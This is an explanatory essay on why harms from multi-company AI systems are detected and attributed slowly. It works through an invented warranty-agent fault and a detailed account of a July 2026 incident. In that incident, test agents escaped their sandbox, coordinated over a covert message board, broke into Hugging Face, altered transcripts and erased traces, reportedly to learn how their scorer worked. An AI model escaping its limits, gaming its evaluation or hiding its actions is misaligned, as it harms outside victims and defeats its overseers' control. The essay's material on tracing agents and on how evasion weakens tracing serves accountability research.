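# Slow detection and disputed blame in AI systems built from many parts

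## How AI products are divided among companies, and where time is lost

An AI product, such as the chat assistant on a shop's website, usually comes from several companies. One firm trains the model, another runs it on its servers, others provide the software and data services around it, and the shop offers the product to customers. Each part that is built or run separately is a component, and the companies and people who supply the product's components and services are its AI supply chain. When the product causes harm, weeks can pass before anyone who can act notices, and more weeks can pass while the companies work out whose part failed.

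*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network of organisations in which one supplies models, computing power, data or money to another. The study began with 36 large model providers and used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations. Many have several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The map probably misses most of the ordinary contracts between a shop and its software suppliers, because public documents leave out private deals and the map is densest around the big model makers.

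### One agent and six parties

An imaginary appliance retailer uses an AI agent, a model that takes actions through tools over many steps, to answer warranty questions. The agent looks up an order, checks the purchase date against a two-year warranty, and either books a repair or turns the customer down. This use is typical. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, found that companies mostly give customer-facing work to narrow agents that follow a handbook of standard procedures. Specialist suppliers sell such agents ready-made, so the buyer needs no engineers of its own.

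Five companies and a customer share this agent. The harness, in the third row of the table, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (builds the model) | Its own training and test results | The model, by issuing a new version | Supply of that model to everyone |
| Cloud host (runs the model) | Text going into and out of the model, while it keeps records | Servers and settings | The retailer's access to the model |
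| Harness maker | Instructions, tool calls and replies that pass through its software | Instructions and tool descriptions | Any tool, or the whole agent |
| Tool provider (runs the order lookup) | Lookup requests and the data it returns | The content and format of that data | The lookup service |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Chat transcripts, receipts, complaints | Warranty policy and the agent's range of tasks | The agent, at once |
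| User (the customer) | One conversation | Nothing | Nothing, except by leaving or complaining |

A model's developer may know nothing about a given conversation with it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a service named Bedrock that offers models from many developers, and according to AWS's *Data protection* page, those developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. How much AWS itself can see depends on the model. According to its *Data retention* page, AWS keeps text from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days and may review it during that time without passing it to Anthropic, but it keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. Even when a deployer buys directly from a developer that hosts its own model, the company running the model sees only the calls that reach it, and not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world, as Chocron, Gressel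 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?*.

Instructions are also split among companies. Each company in the chain can add its own system prompt, the standing text that steers a model before the user types anything, but according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only its own additions. A company can also manage only its own components, not what happens further along the chain, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026).

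The fault begins when the tool provider starts returning dates with the month first. It mentions the change in a release note, but the harness maker's description of the tool still specifies day first. For a dishwasher bought on 1 December 2024, the tool returns 12/01/2024, which the agent reads as 12 January 2024. In March 2026, the customer gets a message that the warranty ran out two months ago. Purchases after the twelfth of a month cause no trouble, because a date such as 12/25/2024 has only one possible reading, so most customers notice nothing.

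The tool provider knows that the format changed but never sees a refusal. The harness maker could see both the date and the refusal but has no receipt to compare them with. The retailer has the receipts but does not see the lookup's raw output.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists faced this difficulty before software engineers did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Two usual answers are hierarchical responsibility, which blames whoever is at the top, and collective responsibility, which spreads the blame over the whole body. Thompson rejected both because he thought they distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's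 conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

Assigning blame by hierarchy works even less well for the warranty agent than for a ministry, because a minister commands the department, while no company in the supply chain commands the rest. Customers will naturally blame the retailer, but it cannot order its harness maker's supplier to do anything. Blaming all the companies collectively would include the cloud host, whose servers worked perfectly.

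The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes her argument that many hands obstruct accountability at four levels. First, companies make software without any one person being responsible for every decision. Second, different groups, some of them outside the company, write different modules. Third, finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable or fit together badly. Fourth, the hardware or its connection to the software can fail. The warranty fault belongs to the third level, because two pieces of software each did what their makers intended but were inconsistent about a date.

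Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: excusing errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and licence terms that let software firms own a product without answering for it. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem of many hands recursive, because a product built by many people may contain a ready-trained model that was also built by many people. They nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can address. That seems right for finding causes, but even a perfect reconstruction of the date error would leave open Thompson's question of which of the people involved deserves blame.

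### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of telling why a system behaved as it did, and it has sources that call for different cures.

Some of the delay comes from the model itself. Developers of machine learning systems do not write out the steps by which a system reaches an answer, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its output. In the warranty case, the model received plenty of dates such as 12/25/2024, which are invalid if read day first. The logs do not show why it kept reading the ambiguous dates that way. To find out, engineers would have to run the model again under varied conditions or study its internal workings.

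Trade secrecy can delay a diagnosis even when one company has the information needed to make it. The harness maker could find the outdated line in its tool description in a minute, but it treats that text as confidential and the retailer has no right to read it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason why knowledge of a risk stays with one supplier. It also allows for more innocent explanations. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies are combined.

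Records split between companies also cause trouble, even when everyone is willing to help. The tool provider files its lookups by request number and the retailer files its chats by conversation number, and nothing links the two. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain: each organisation can log its own agents' activity, but investigators cannot join the logs unless the companies have built shared identifiers beforehand.

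In practice these sources mix. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that every boundary between organisations adds proprietary limits, unequal information and gaps in documentation, and gives each party a chance to pass on the blame. Still, a company that mistakes one source for another will waste effort. A contract clause would have helped the retailer read its supplier's tool description, whereas research into the inner workings of models would not have.

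### The incident clock

Six moments mark the course of an incident. The dates below continue the invented example.

| Moment | What happens | Date (2026) | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | The lookup returns dates month first | 2 March | 0 |
| First signal | A customer disputes a refusal; a clerk corrects it as a one-off | 9 March | 7 |
| Recognition | A manager sees a pattern in the corrected refusals | 30 March | 28 |
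| Containment | The retailer sends all warranty questions to staff | 31 March | 29 |
| Attribution | Engineers show that the date formats conflict | 24 April | 53 |
| Remedy | A corrected agent returns; the retailer reopens wrongly refused claims | 15 May | 74 |

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault until someone able to act recognises it, which here took 28 days. There was nothing to notice for the first seven days. For the other 21, the retailer had a complaint on file, but the clerk who handled it had no reason to think it was more than a slip. The attribution delay runs from recognition to a supported account of who or what caused the fault, which took 25 days, from 30 March to 24 April. The remedy came 21 days after that.

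Containment means action that stops a harm from continuing or spreading, whether or not anyone knows the cause. The retailer contained the harm 24 days before attribution with a crude measure, taking the agent off warranty questions. If the agent wrongly refused six customers a day, it would have refused 174 by 31 March. Had the retailer waited for the engineers' account before acting, the total would have been 318.

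Delay also destroys evidence. If the host deletes prompts after 30 days and the engineers ask for them on 10 April, the oldest surviving record dates from 11 March. The records from the fault's first nine days are gone, so the engineers can't compare the agent's behaviour just before and just after the format changed.

These intervals are invented, but real ones look similar. On 5 August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained early in the month, but this looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. It deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error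 began. Two other faults overlapped with this one. The share of misrouted traffic also differed by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's own privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could open. For one of the other faults, the company withdrew a suspect change from its Sonnet 4 model as a precaution, although its engineers had failed to reproduce the bug there and had not established the cause.

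A second case shows that users can suspect the wrong part of a system. In March and April 2026, users reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which affected its coding agent and related products. The interface through which other companies call the model was unaffected. One bug, live from 26 March to 10 April, made the harness discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. In both cases, one company had built the model and the faulty software, and its engineers could talk to each other. Finding a fault is unlikely to be faster when it involves five companies with separate logs and separate lawyers.

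### Cause, authority, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" bundles together several questions, and the clock can stop for one of them while it runs on for the rest.

Causal attribution means finding which component or step produced an outcome. Principal attribution means finding the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acted. Principal attribution is trivial for the warranty agent, since the retailer's name is at the top of the chat window. It becomes hard when someone else's agent makes contact uninvited. Chocron and colleagues describe a victim who can see the harmful actions but not the account behind them, and a model host that has the account in its logs but no efficient way to find the right session. Reid and colleagues point to failures within a single organisation, such as several people sharing one set of credentials, so that the record identifies the agent but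 not the person behind it. Causal attribution can fail even with complete records when causation is diffuse, meaning that harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no step was decisive.

Neither kind of attribution amounts to a verdict. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses in which someone can be responsible for an event:

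- **Causal responsibility** requires only being *a* cause. The test they suggest is whether the act was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The new date format passes, and so does the outdated tool description, because without either one the refusals would not have happened. Each supplier can truthfully point at the other.
- **Role-responsibility** covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. Somebody should have checked release notes against tool descriptions. In the example nobody had that job.
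- **Legal liability** means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers.
- **Moral responsibility** requires that the person helped to cause the event, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires in addition that they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An engineer at the harness maker who never received the release note may escape it.

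Liability and moral responsibility both require causation, but causation alone is not enough to establish either. Porter and colleagues think people forget this often enough to do harm. NHS England, for example, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot be liable or blameworthy, so an inquiry should not end at "the agent got it wrong". It should not end with the nearest human being either. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The clerk who corrected the first refusal on 9 March and told nobody would be a similarly convenient person to blame.

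So the retailer can settle some of these questions early and leave the others open. It knew from the first day that the agent acted on its authority. It owed repairs to customers with valid warranties, whoever had mixed up the dates. It received an explanation of the cause on 24 April, but its dispute with the two suppliers over who pays for the reopened claims could easily continue for a year after the repairs are done. The question of whether any individual deserves blame may never be settled.

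People who want to shorten these delays disagree about where to begin. Some would start by recording every input, output, tool call and hand-off, so that investigators can trace a failure from one company to the next and back to an agent's owner. Others reply that there is usually a warning already, like the complaint of 9 March, and that managers should be held accountable for ignoring it. Those who favor a legal approach would assign responsibility in advance, by statute and contract, so that each company knows what it must watch, report and pay for. Still others expect complex systems to fail in ways nobody can quickly explain, so they focus on containing failures faster and accept learning the cause later.

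## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had noticed agents going beyond their set limits on three earlier occasions but did not know that they had reached another company. The two companies did not discover until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. Both have published enough to date most of the events, and people on every side of the argument about delay can cite the case.

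The agents passed through systems that belonged to several organisations, although they were not part of a product. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that keep its public products from helping with hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog.

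### Three warnings at OpenAI

The trouble began during a training run on 8 May, when an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that it could not complete because it depended on files on Google Drive. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a different missing file. Other agents found such notes and answered them, and the server became a message board for agents in separate environments. OpenAI's staff reconstructed these events from the logs, and the company published the account in a technical report in August. They traced the first file that an agent left on the server to 20 April, before the spreadsheet task.

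By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest observation by OpenAI's staff that the technical report mentions, and the report describes no resulting action.

On 11 June, OpenAI started training a new research model built for persistence, according to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. During training, the model could access the package server and the messages earlier agents had left there. OpenAI's later reviews found that in rare cases agents learned during training to cooperate through improvised channels, and that the training rewarded them for it. Leaving the message board open for those weeks therefore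 probably gave the new model practice at cooperating this way.

The second warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the package server, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Some hacking was expected in a test of hacking skill, which may have made the alert look less serious than it would have elsewhere.

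On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw, which OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July. But the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though the company's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

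Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been running for less than two days.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

That day agents also set up a new message board on the package server. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, later studied how they used it. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their remit excluded the company's own response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved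 ran on the persistent research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Impossible tasks drove much of this activity. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Both companies at first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. They held the answers back because they assumed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not built such a check. In METR's view, the roughly 700 agents involved attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some commentators object to calling the agents "rogue", but the agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside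 the scope of their task.

On 10 July, agents searching for useful material reached Hugging Face, where one found working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. An agent first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon agents were running commands on those systems, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

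Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That count leaves out the internal database, credentials and source code that the agents also reached, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

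### How Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely attacks from routine noise in its security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this system exposed the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to a summary of that account by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had raised signals, but the alerts were not rated severe enough and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals late.

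It is uncertain how late Hugging Face detected the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had done so "earlier this week", which points to Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday the 11th. Detection therefore took at most two and a half days, and possibly only hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so weekend cover may have been part of the problem.

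While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from a third party's server that the agents had used as a base. Investigators used these logs and Hugging Face's own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on the 11th. Reading the entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face had its own AI agents read them.

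Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their developers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

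Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. The model also helped to decode the agents' disguised traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets in them.

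Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but it did not blame the providers for having safeguards. METR's investigators later had the same problem inside OpenAI, where filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without filters. OpenAI has also admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives trusted security teams wider access.

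### Two investigations become one

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It could say that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer. It wanted to know whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. (Willison's timeline has this enquiry under 16 July, but OpenAI's report dates it to the 17th.)

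At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to suspect a break-in at Hugging Face, because the alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI, this second attack contributed nothing to the earlier break-in. The discovery was partly luck, since OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate without the second attack.

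On 20 July, responders went through files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They found credentials for Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It also recognised the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server, because both had turned up in its investigation.

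OpenAI made the link public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that this was five days after the first disclosure. Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July the company ended training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

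| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff first observe forbidden activity (about 26 May) | Link to Hugging Face (20 July) | 55 |
| Alert after which staff let the run continue (27 June) | OpenAI fully blocks the evaluation (20 July) | 23 |
| Responders find the package server compromised (5 July) | Next alert at OpenAI (19 July) | 14 |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face begins (11 July) | Link to Hugging Face (20 July) | 9 |
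| Hugging Face's public disclosure (16 July) | Link to Hugging Face (20 July) | 4 |
| Link to Hugging Face (20 July) | Shutdown of the last model version found (29 July) | 9 |

The 55-day figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the first observation only to "around the same time" as the events of 26 May. The 23-day figure would be 22 days if counted to when responders began to stop runs.

The detection delay depends on what counts as the fault. If the fault is that agents were escaping their sandbox, someone at OpenAI knew almost at once, and nearly all the lost time came after detection. If it is the break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face recognised it within two and a half days and OpenAI took nine. I put more weight on the escape, because OpenAI could have acted on it before anyone outside was harmed.

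The attack also had to be contained twice. Hugging Face protected itself on 13 July, a week before it learned who was behind the attack. But only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and they kept working until 19 July and attacked OpenAI's own systems too.

### What each company could see

OpenAI held the most revealing evidence. It had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, which it has since used to test its review system. It also had the message board where agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials at 05:04 UTC on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first leak. Proof linking the agents to the intrusion was therefore on OpenAI's server for nine days before anyone at the company made the connection.

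Hugging Face could see what happened on its own machines and, from the recovered logs, some of what the agents had done beforehand. It made quick progress on causal attribution and none on principal attribution. Its view was also too narrow to show how many agents were involved. Its timeline describes the work of "the agent", while METR, investigating from inside OpenAI, counted about 700. The address of OpenAI's package server was somewhere in Hugging Face's evidence, but OpenAI's report does not date its discovery. The address was one among thousands of log entries, and Hugging Face may not have recognized its significance until OpenAI called.

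The other companies saw less of the intrusion. JFrog had made the package server, but OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog learned of the flaws when OpenAI reported them. The server that the agents used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had found that account's password publicly available, so the service had suffered no breach that might have alerted it.

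This was a broken attribution chain of the kind Reid and colleagues describe. The companies had no shared identifier, but the stolen credentials happened to serve as one because both companies had a copy and one asked the other about them.

Even the finished timelines do not quite match. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's account, the first recovered command with full administrator rights ran on the Modal customer's server at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34, seven and a half hours later. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts that investigators relied on.

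### Corrections and press reports

Hugging Face had trouble describing the server that the agents used as a base. Its 27 July timeline, in the version quoted in Willison's blog post *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), placed the server "on a third-party provider's infrastructure". A reader could easily conclude that the agents had hacked the provider. Reuters identified the provider as Modal on 28 July. Forlini's article the next day still included the statement that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, along with the correction that Hugging Face had just made. Modal's infrastructure was intact, but one of its customers had left an unprotected service open to the public.

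A second misunderstanding concerned the owner of that service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who tied it to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. This suggested that the agents had broken into systems run by the people who made their test. On 30 July, Hugging Face added a correction saying that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had played no part in OpenAI's evaluation. According to Dubach, the correction also explained that an unknown third party had set up the service and labelled it CyberGym, and that it had a point of access that the genuine software lacks. The source may have relied on the label.

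Hugging Face also made two smaller changes. It had written too confidently that the five datasets contained answers to the test, and now wrote that their names and files suggested a connection. It then distinguished the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems.

OpenAI says it informed Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the intrusion. The Tom's Hardware headline, that OpenAI "took ten days to tell" Hugging Face, instead gives the impression that OpenAI knew and kept quiet. It would be fairer to criticize OpenAI for taking nine days to make the link when three warnings were already on file.

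In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI left out that the alert concerned a different attack and that Hugging Face's reply had revealed the connection. OpenAI also described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but clarified a week later that it was an internal prototype, never intended for release.

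### Later discoveries

The known extent of the incident kept growing after the agents had stopped. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. For the attack, the agents had used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage. They had only read data in the other two.

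The August report also described how, on 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, agents in an unrelated training workload used credentials exposed by Hugging Face's users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected, but its agents had acted on Hugging Face's platform without permission at about the time its staff first noticed that something was wrong.

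Outsiders found more evidence in public places. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, is based on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. The founders of Parse, a start-up, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they came across a chain of shortened web links with fragments of code hidden in them. With several other researchers, they collected the links from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, which they described on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

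The researchers' evidence shows, among other things, that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and tried to delete traces of their work. Some of this was less new than the researchers thought, because OpenAI's August report had already mentioned access to Hugging Face's messaging platform. Hugging Face told the researchers that the material duplicated what its own investigation had found, and that it had revoked the exposed credentials in July. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this collection of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months.

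## The view that better records and traceable agents come first

When an unknown AI agent does damage, the victim has the evidence of the harm, but the host, the company that runs the agent's model, has the name of the account behind the agent in its logs. People who put records first think this split explains much of the delay in attribution and would remain even if every manager were alert and every contract clear.

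Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators, given enough time, can find an agent's owner by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But every case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can produce cases faster than people can investigate them. Chocron and colleagues point to reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

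### Tracing an agent to an account

Suppose an agent of unknown origin floods the imaginary retailer's support chat with false refund claims. Under the protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose, the retailer reports the messages to an authority that model hosts have agreed to deal with, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority then starts the search:

1. It answers the agent in the chat and plants something distinctive in the reply, such as an invented reference code. The researchers call this a canary.
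2. It notes when the agent read the reply, and sends each participating host the code and a narrow time window around that moment.
3. Each host searches the text that entered its models during the window.
4. A host that finds the code looks up the account. It can warn or suspend the owner itself, or pass the match to the authority for legal action.

This answers part of the privacy objection. The retailer never sees the host's logs, the authority learns only about sessions that match, and ordinary users do not have to register their agents in advance. Hosts would also record and limit the authority's requests to discourage speculative searches.

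The search takes little computation because it covers only the sessions active in the window. In a speed test, search time rose in proportion to the number of documents, up to 13,000. A large host would have far more to search, but it could divide the work among many machines.

In the experiments, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes never reach it because speech recognition garbles them or a web-reading agent strips them out. When a language model extracted the text from web pages, the best-placed codes still got through more than 60% of the time. A dishonest owner can defeat codes altogether by having another program paraphrase everything before the model reads it.

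The researchers therefore deal with dishonest owners by planting traits that survive paraphrase, such as a caller's mood combined with a certain topic. The authority secretly picks a few traits from a list of about thirty, and the host's software counts how many of them appear in each session. The results below are for five planted traits. "Targeted rewriting" means that the owner knows the whole list, but not which five were picked, and disguises every listed trait it finds.

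| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Traced, no evasion | Traced after paraphrase | Traced after targeted rewriting | Innocent sessions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the low false-match rates in the last column would implicate many innocent sessions. If 100,000 conversations are active in the window, a rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 innocent sessions alongside the guilty one. A stricter rule requiring six of the nine traits to match would reduce that to 200, but it finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore have the host produce a ranked list for people to review, since almost all the accounts on it would belong to innocent users and suspending them all would punish those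 users.

Evasion also makes the messages less useful to an attacker. In one test on conversations, targeted rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which a swindler needs. An owner who instead discarded every conversation with a suspicious number of traits would lose 84% of the innocent ones. These figures come from synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, so the rates on a real host's traffic could be quite different.

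The method also requires the agent to read a mark. If the agent does not come back, the authority must guess where it will go next and plant the mark there. Sometimes the victim already has a usable mark, because any long string that was unique in the time window will do. The stolen credentials that linked the two investigations in July 2026 served as such a mark by accident. If a search procedure had existed, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials and sent them to the large hosts on 13 July, a week before OpenAI asked about them. OpenAI would still have had to search its own research runs, whereas the protocol assumes that each session belongs to a customer's account.

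If an agent's owner runs its model on their own machines, no host has a record of the session. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a downloaded model, and an attacker could use one just as easily. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their protocol. They argue that most capable agents, including those of criminals, rely on hosted models because these are stronger and spare the owner the cost of hardware. That is plausible, but the exclusion means the protocol will catch careless owners more reliably than determined ones.

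### What a useful trace contains

With the retailer's own warranty agent, everyone knows whose agent it is, and the question is what went wrong. Here investigators need a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and hand-offs. To be useful across companies, it should include:

- the version of each component, because a fault often begins with an update
- timestamps, and one request identifier that every company copies into its own log
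- each tool call, with the data that came back
- what the agent had permission to do, and who gave that permission

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also proposes recording the instructions the agent received for each tool, where half of the warranty fault lay. It would include the settings engineers need to rerun the model under the same conditions.

The invented trace below covers one refusal on 5 March 2026. All three companies have filed their entries under the same request number.

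| Time | Company | Recorded step | Versions and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Retailer | Customer asks for a dishwasher repair | Warranty policy 7 |
| 10:14:03 | Harness maker | Agent asks the lookup for the purchase date | Model version 4.1; tool description 3 (day first); retailer permits reading of orders |
| 10:14:04 | Tool provider | Lookup returns 12/01/2024 | Lookup version 5 (month first) |
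| 10:14:06 | Harness maker | Agent takes the date as 12 January 2024 and refuses | Retailer permits refusals without review |
| 10:14:07 | Retailer | Customer receives the refusal; receipt shows 1 December 2024 | Warranty policy 7 |

An engineer with all five rows could spot the conflict between "day first" and "month first" in minutes. In the original example, attribution took 25 days. (Longer traces are harder, and inferring a cause from one is a problem of its own.)

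Suppose the harness maker's two rows were missing. The tool provider's date is correct in its own format and agrees with the receipt, so the two companies whose rows remain would have evidence of a valid warranty, followed three seconds later by a refusal. Nobody could establish whether the agent received the date, which model version and tool description it was using, or whether it was allowed to refuse without a clerk's review. The harness maker could blame the model, the developer could blame the harness, and the remaining records would be consistent with both claims. The cloud host's copy of the text would fill much of the gap if the host had kept it. Losing only the tool provider's row would matter less, because the harness maker has its own copy of the returned date.

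OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation, has drafted a common format for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered, which can differ from the one requested. The field for the model's provider may be wrong when one company relays requests to another. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the conventions were still in development in August 2026, with no official release. The AI company TinyFish points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits, which an auditor also wants to know.

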